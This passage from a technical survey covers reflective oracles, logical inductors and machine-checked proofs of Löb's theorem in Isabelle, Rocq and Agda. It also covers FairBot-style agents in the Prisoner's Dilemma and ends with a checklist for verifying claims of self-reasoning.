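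With a reflective oracle, each player asks one question. Let r be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and s the probability that the second does. For the first player, heads earns s dollars on average and tails earns 1 − s. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the comparison into a machine that returns 1 with probability

(s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s.

So the first player asks the oracle whether this machine returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second player's machine returns 1 with probability 1 − r. Running the first player's machine involves running the second player's program, but that program only queries the oracle, so there is no infinite regress.

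If s were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. Then r = 1, the second player would always choose tails, and s = 0, a contradiction. The case where s is below 1/2 fails in the same way. So s = 1/2, and by a similar argument r = 1/2. Game theory usually assumes that players can randomize their strategies, but here the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

In general, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so these agents defect against each other. Each agent evaluates an action by substituting it for its own output while leaving the opponent's program unchanged. FairBot's cooperation depends on a proof connecting the two outputs, which these agents don't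 search for.

### Which reflective oracles we can compute

Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give correct answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the questions refer only to each other and there is a limit on how often each machine consults the oracle. Any method of finding a Nash equilibrium can therefore be used to find these answers.

No program can approximate, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Suppose one could. By the recursion theorem, we could write a program D that uses it to estimate this probability to within 1/4 for the question "Does D return 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" D returns 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If D returned 1, the oracle would certainly answer yes, so the estimate would be at least 3/4 and D would return 0 instead. If D returned 0, the oracle would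 certainly answer no, so the estimate would be at most 1/4 and D would return 1 instead.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to machines with more than two outputs. It also notes that other reflective oracles aren't limit-computable, because a machine may run forever. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle can assign output 1 any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. For machines that never halt, the oracle can assign any probabilities, including ones that encode information no program could compute.

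### Agents that learn to predict each other

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Suppose each player in a long game starts with beliefs about the others' possible strategies and plays the best response to those beliefs. The players learn to predict each other if each one's beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. But a best response can be more complicated than any strategy the player considered. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

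The strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can follow form such a set, which includes every computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with suitable beliefs over this set approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. If the players don't know the game, they can still approach one with a modified strategy that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current beliefs, and acts on it for a while.

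Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that this kind of learning almost always fails after small random changes to the payoffs. In matching pennies, players randomize only if both choices have exactly equal value, and after a random change the probability of equality is zero. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set is countable, so it doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result then depends on a very convenient oracle.

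The method also applies to an agent that predicts itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, plans its whole future. Self-AIXI instead chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones from a model of its own behaviour. Earlier work assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered, but did not give a set of strategies for which this is true. Reflective oracles provide such a set.

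*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends self-prediction to agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. According to its abstract, agents that reason about others running similar algorithms can cooperate in ways unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from the environment. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) returns to prediction alone. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, but it is not computable, so it doesn't consider a world that contains a predictor like itself. Fallenstein and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that a version with a reflective oracle could consider such a world.

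### Logical induction

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* and reflective oracles both require more than any computer can do. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI, presents an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. The algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence and revises it each day, often before anyone could prove or disprove the sentence.

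The shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), bases the definition on a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the algorithm gives a sentence a probability of 50% on some day, traders can buy or sell shares in it that day for 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits.

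For each day n, let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Every price looks bad in hindsight:

| Price of Sₙ on day n | Sₙ is | Best trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | buy | 60 cents |
| 49 cents | true | buy | 51 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell | 50 cents |
| 60 cents | false | sell | 60 cents |

The algorithm avoids these losses because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader can't switch abruptly from buying a share at any price below 50 cents to selling one at 50. It could move gradually from buying one share at 49.9 cents to selling one at 50.1, trading nothing at 50. A fixed-point theorem for continuous functions then guarantees that the algorithm can find prices at which the traders together gain almost nothing.

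The price of Sₙ approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 55 cents each time. The price also can't settle at exactly 50 cents or just above it, because all later sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling every day. So the price keeps moving above and below 50 cents, by smaller and smaller amounts.

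### How far a logical inductor trusts itself

Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. In the limit, the probability an inductor assigns to a sentence today matches the probability it expects to assign later. Its probability today for a sentence φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 90%, is also at least about 90%. Both properties hold even if the inductor has not yet computed the later probability or done the reasoning that leads to it.

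The assumption "above 90 cents" needs a gradual cutoff because a sharp one causes a problem with sentences like "the later price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the inductor assumes the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is certainly false, so the inductor shouldn't trust that price. A gradual cutoff removes the problem because the inductor can't tell exactly which side of 50 cents the later price falls on.

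This comes close to the trust in conclusions it hadn't seen yet that the parent agent in the last section couldn't get from PA. But it covers only the same inductor at a later time, so a successor with a different design would need a separate argument. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The definition allows traders to make a limited profit, so an inductor can badly misprice a finite number of sentences, including the ones that matter for a decision to rewrite itself.

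### Comparison with modal fixed points

The opposite-doing program tests whether a solution exists. To test whether it is unique, we can use a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 1 if and only if the answer is yes. The oracle is correct if it always answers yes, because the machine then always returns 1. It is also correct if it always answers no, or if it answers yes with probability 1/2. Similarly, when we assign probabilities to sentences, "my probability is above one half" can have probability 0 or 1. The corresponding sentence about proof, Henkin's p ↔ □p, has only one solution.

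| | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? | Can a program compute it? | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal fixed points | yes, if every self-reference is inside a box | yes, up to provable equivalence | yes, as a formula | yes |
| Reflective probabilities | yes, by Kakutani's theorem | no | no, but some are limit-computable | within any positive error |
| Reflective oracles | yes, by Kakutani's theorem | no, there can be one for each Nash equilibrium | no, but some are limit-computable | within any positive error |
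| Logical inductors | yes | no | yes, for each day's prices | only in the limit |

Reflective oracles are not unique, which creates a problem when agents have to predict each other. Suppose two players win only if they both choose heads or both choose tails. One reflective oracle makes both choose heads, and another makes both choose tails. If the players use different oracles, each predicts the other wrongly and both lose. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical that all players use the same oracle, but find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. Two FairBots don't need to share anything like this, because PA proves the same outcome for both.

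## Checking the construction in a proof assistant

People wrote the proofs about these agents by hand, and some contained mistakes. Fallenstein had to fix the uniqueness argument for modal agents, and one restatement of the bounded Löb theorem had too weak a growth condition. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. Researchers have used several to check the diagonal lemma, Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem.

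### Where hand proofs go wrong

The notation □φ hides the step from the formula φ to the number ⌜φ⌝ that encodes it. Bailitis (2024) points out in *Löb's Theorem in Coq* that Prov(φ) isn't a formula, because only an expression for a number can replace the variable in Prov(x), so we have to write Prov(⌜φ⌝). Similarly, an arrow joins two formulas, but a statement about proofs needs a function that takes ⌜φ⌝ and ⌜ψ⌝ to ⌜φ → ψ⌝, and PA has to prove facts about that function.

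Careless substitution can also change a formula's meaning. The formula ∃y ¬(y = x) means that some number differs from x, which is true for every x. Simply replacing x with y gives ∃y ¬(y = y), which is false. Renaming the bound variable first avoids this, but then every lemma about substitution has to deal with renaming.

It is also easy to overlook a condition. The diagonal lemma requires F(x) to have no free variable other than x. Suppose we ignored this and used the formula x = y. We would get a sentence ψ with

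PA ⊢ ψ ↔ ⌜ψ⌝ = y.

Since y doesn't occur in ψ, we could replace y with any number. Using ⌜ψ⌝ would make ψ provable, and using any other number would make ψ refutable. Critch's parametric lemma avoids this contradiction by leaving the extra variable free in ψ as well.

The derivability conditions are the largest gap. Lawrence Paulson began the project described in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the second incompleteness theorem rigorously. Paulson came to sympathise, because most published proofs omit substantial steps. He followed an unusually detailed proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski, but even that contained small errors, such as an axiom for "or" that used "and", which Świerczkowski had defined in terms of "or".

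### What a machine check covers

A successful check shows that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Someone still has to judge whether those definitions mean what the author intended. Even stating the second incompleteness theorem requires defining provability, and Paulson compares the necessary definitions to a computer program many pages long. A mistake in those definitions could produce a correct proof about the wrong predicate.

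We need checked proofs of the derivability conditions, D1 to D3, as well as a proof that the predicate picks out the right theorems. Rosser's predicate picks out the right theorems, but Löb's theorem fails for it.

The proof assistant could have a bug. A checked theorem about a formula also doesn't establish that a running program implements the formula, or that the program's search will finish in a reasonable time.

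### Encoding syntax as finite sets

In *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2014), Paulson uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check both theorems. Natarajan Shankar had already checked the first theorem in 1986, and Russell O'Connor and John Harrison later did so with other proof assistants. Paulson writes that apparently no one had machine-checked the second theorem before him.

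Instead of PA, he used a theory of hereditarily finite sets, or HF. These are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite sets, starting from the empty set. HF has three axioms:

- 0 is the empty set.
- x ⊳ y is the set x with y added as a member.
- If 0 has a property, and x ⊳ y has it whenever x and y do, then every set has it.

HF and PA can each interpret the other, so they are equally strong. But HF can represent a list of symbols as a set, without using powers of primes. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs, which hosts the files, this means the formal theory doesn't need a definition of multiplication.

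Paulson handled bound variables in two ways. For formulas, he used an Isabelle package that treats formulas as identical if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. With this package, it takes two steps to prove that two substitutions can happen in either order. O'Connor had needed a 1,900-line induction to prove this together with two other facts. For the codes of formulas, Paulson replaced each bound variable with a number that identifies its quantifier.

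The second theorem depends on this lemma:

If α is a Σ sentence, then HF proves α → □α.

Σ sentences are built from simple statements with "and", "or", "there is" and "for all" over a limited range. D3 is the special case where α is □φ. The proof is by induction on how α is built. The parts of α can have free variables, so the induction has to cover formulas with free variables. This requires long deductions inside HF about inserting unspecified values into quoted text. Paulson thinks these deductions are unavoidable. He added a rule for reasoning from assumptions because proving anything in Świerczkowski's original system would have been practically impossible. The whole development takes just under 12,400 lines.

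*Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis, 2024) extended this work to Löb's theorem. The main proof follows the earlier twelve-line argument, with extra steps to show that each formula is a sentence. The extension is short because Paulson had already done the hard part. His results provide the derivability conditions, and D3 takes a single line. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) gives the length as about 100 lines, of which 60 are the main proof.

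### A shortcut that stops before Löb's theorem

Bailitis and colleagues also looked for a less laborious proof. They used Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and assumed a version of Church's thesis, which states that for every function f from numbers to numbers in Rocq's logic, some formula of PA represents f. This assumption is consistent with Rocq's logic and removes the need to construct formulas for functions such as diag. They used it to prove the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem and the first incompleteness theorem.

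But the assumption isn't enough for Löb's theorem. Let A(x, y) represent the function that adds one. The assumption guarantees that PA proves A(n, n′) for each particular number n, but not that PA proves the general statement ∀x A(x, x′). For example, A(x, y) could be this formula:

y = x′, and x does not encode a PA proof of ⊥.

If PA is consistent, this formula represents the function correctly, because PA can check each particular n. But if PA proved ∀x A(x, x′), it would prove its own consistency.

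The same difficulty affects provability. The assumption gives a predicate that holds of exactly the provable sentences and satisfies D1. In a talk on the project, Bailitis (2024) says that such a predicate expresses provability "externally". Löb's theorem needs a predicate that expresses it internally, so that PA can prove statements about arbitrary proofs, as D2 and D3 require.

Bailitis and colleagues therefore proved Löb's theorem in Rocq by assuming the derivability conditions as well. They also began to construct a predicate that satisfies them. To make this easier, they added symbols to PA for handling lists, since a proof is a list of formulas. They proved D1 and D2 for this predicate but left D3 for future work. D2 was their most intricate proof, at about 400 lines. The Rocq files total 2,600 lines.

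D3 therefore takes the most work to prove in both projects. It required Paulson's long induction in Isabelle, and it is still missing from the work presented in Rocq.

### Proofs as typed programs

In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) avoid encoding proofs as numbers. They use Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. In Agda, a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof of A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A false proposition is a type that no program has.

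The Agda construction represents □X as the type of syntax trees for programs of type X, where a syntax tree is a program's text stored as structured data. Agda's types allow only trees of correctly typed programs, so every tree of type □X is a valid proof of X. A program of type □X → X is an interpreter, because it takes the text of a program and returns that program's result.

The first of the three formalizations takes 12 lines. It defines a tiny language with a single rule, Löb, which turns a program f of type □X → X into a program of type X. A translation of the language into Agda shows that this rule is safe. The translation of Löb(f) runs f on the syntax tree of Löb(f). This isn't circular, because translating Löb(f) only requires translating the smaller program f.

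They prove that adding Löb's theorem to the language as a rule is consistent. They concede that having the theorem as a rule may make it "seem as though we've proven absolutely nothing". The consistency result holds for any language with a similar translation, in which the meaning of each rule doesn't depend on what the other rules are.

The second formalization takes about 100 lines and proves Löb's theorem from an assumption about quines. For every type F(x) that mentions the code of a type, it assumes that there is a type Q, with programs that convert between Q and F(⌜Q⌝). This is the diagonal lemma for types. If F(x) is "if x is provable, then X", the assumption gives a type H that is interchangeable with □H → X. Now suppose we have a program f of type □X → X:

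1. Quoting the conversion from H to □H → X gives a program of type □H → □X.
2. Running f on the result gives a program of type □H → X.
3. Converting this program gives a program h of type H.
4. Converting h back and running it on its own syntax tree gives a result of type X.

Step 1 also uses built-in rules that correspond to D2 and D3. The translation into Agda shows that these rules are safe without deriving them from the axioms of arithmetic. The 100 lines therefore leave out that derivation, which took Paulson the most work.

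The third formalization constructs the quine from a template, as we did in Python. It assumes only a function that puts quotation marks around a syntax tree. The template is difficult to assign a type because it has a blank for a copy of itself, which also has a blank for a copy of itself, and so on, so the type seems to be infinitely long. The formalization therefore stores the template in a pair with a description of its blank. All such pairs have the same type. When the program unpacks a pair, it checks the description and returns a dummy value if the description is wrong, which never happens here.

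The code for this version is long, so it is in separate files. A further step would be to construct the syntax trees and the quoting function within type theory instead of building them into the language. Gross reports in *lob* having started work on a typed quine with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015. *lob* also contains a version of Löb's theorem based on axioms.

| Development | Main assumptions | Length in lines |
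|---|---|---|
| Both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle | no added axioms | under 12,400 |
| Löb's theorem in Isabelle | no added axioms, but uses the development above | about 100 |
| Löb's theorem in Rocq | Church's thesis for PA and the derivability conditions | 2,600, including the partial work on the predicate |
| First Agda version | Löb's theorem as a rule | 12 |
| Second Agda version | quines, and rules for quoted programs | about 100 |
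| Third Agda version | a quoting function and syntax trees | not stated |

### FairBot in Agda

Gross and colleagues also define agents for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent takes its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that is true if the agent cooperates. They define CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot this way, but leave the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise.

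An appendix proves this in a simpler language that has no general type for agents. The checked theorem is that □A → B and □B → A together imply A and B, where A is the statement that one player cooperates and B is the statement that the other does. The language has Löb's theorem as a rule, so the proof checks only the last part of the argument for FairBot. The agents return propositions instead of moves, and turning them into programs that play the game would require a limited proof search, which the paper doesn't include.

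### Why some languages can't interpret themselves

A programming language is total if all its programs halt. Gross and colleagues show that a total language in which Löb's theorem holds can't contain its own interpreter. Such an interpreter would provide a program of type □X → X for every type X. Löb's theorem would then give a program of every type, including ⊥, which has no programs.

This is the programming version of PA's inability to prove □φ → φ for every φ.

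The result doesn't affect Python, which can run a Python interpreter because its programs don't have to halt. Agda can interpret the small languages above because it is a larger language. The argument also doesn't rule out an interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps and may return "no answer yet", since its type isn't □X → X.

Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg's self-interpreter for Fω, a language whose programs always halt, is an apparent counterexample. It shows that totality alone doesn't rule out a self-interpreter. Gross and colleagues explain that their version of Löb's theorem doesn't hold for this interpreter because it doesn't represent types as separate syntax.

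### A proof built like a quine

In *Open technical problem*, Critch asks for a new proof of Löb's theorem that would be easier to understand. The usual proof relies on the sentence L, "if this sentence is provable, then C", which many people find confusing. Critch observes that documents often refer to themselves but single sentences rarely do, so he wants the whole proof to refer to itself. It would look something like this:

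1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. So C is provable.
3. If C is provable, then C is true. So C.

Line 1 is the difficult step. Justifying it by checking every line of the proof leads to the same regress as pasting a program's text into itself.

Line 1 could instead use the code number of a different proof of C. Since PA proves □C → C, the usual proof of Löb's theorem gives us one. That works, but it relies on the proof that Critch wants to replace. He estimated that finding a suitable proof would take him about three months.

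A reader replied that the Agda work had already settled the question. Critch disagreed because that proof still uses a sentence like L. He is right, since the type H in the second formalization is interchangeable with □H → X.

Another reader argued that the usual proof is already built like a quine. Its last step runs a program on its own quotation, as step 4 of the Agda proof shows. The reader thought any new proof would need an equally complicated way to refer to itself, which Critch's outline would only hide in line 1. Critch agreed that his proof would need much of the same machinery, and perhaps more, but still thought it would help people who find L strange. Nobody in the discussion produced the proof. Critch could later prove cooperation without L by using Payor's lemma, but the lemma starts from a different assumption.

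### Reflection in HOL and provability logic in Lean

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar describe a tool that lets the proof assistant HOL4 infer φ from "φ is provable". By Löb's theorem, HOL4's logic alone can't justify this step for every φ, so they assume that a certain very large infinite set exists.

With this assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic, in which everything the logic proves is true. For each φ, the tool then proves that φ has the same meaning inside and outside the model, so φ follows. The theory used to justify the proofs is stronger than the theory they are written in, as in the finite sequence of theories that a parent agent could use for its offspring. To handle systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

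Foundation, a library for the proof assistant Lean, covers both incompleteness theorems and provability logic. It includes Solovay's theorem, which Barasz and Herreshoff's program for modal agents relies on when it uses GL to work out what PA can prove.

### A checklist for self-reasoning agents

These five questions are for checking a claim that an agent reasons correctly about its own code. They cover the points where such claims most often fail. The last column gives the answers for the claim that two copies of Critch's bounded FairBot cooperate.

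| Question | What to check | Bounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory does it use? | Does the claim need the theory to be sound, or only consistent? Does a successor use the same theory? | PA with binary numerals, and no successors |
| Which provability predicate? | Does it satisfy D1, D2 and D3? If the search has a limit, how much does each condition add to the proof's length? | the standard predicate, limited to k characters |
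| Which fixed-point theorem? | Is every self-reference inside a box? Does the theorem give a unique answer, or only show that one exists? | the parametric diagonal lemma and the bounded Löb theorem |
| What is the search limit? | Is the required limit known? Could a real computer search that far? | any k above some threshold, which apparently nobody has calculated |
| Which parts has a machine checked? | What do the files assume? Do they cover the program that will run, or only a formula? | the Agda proof covers FairBot without a limit, with Löb's theorem as a rule |
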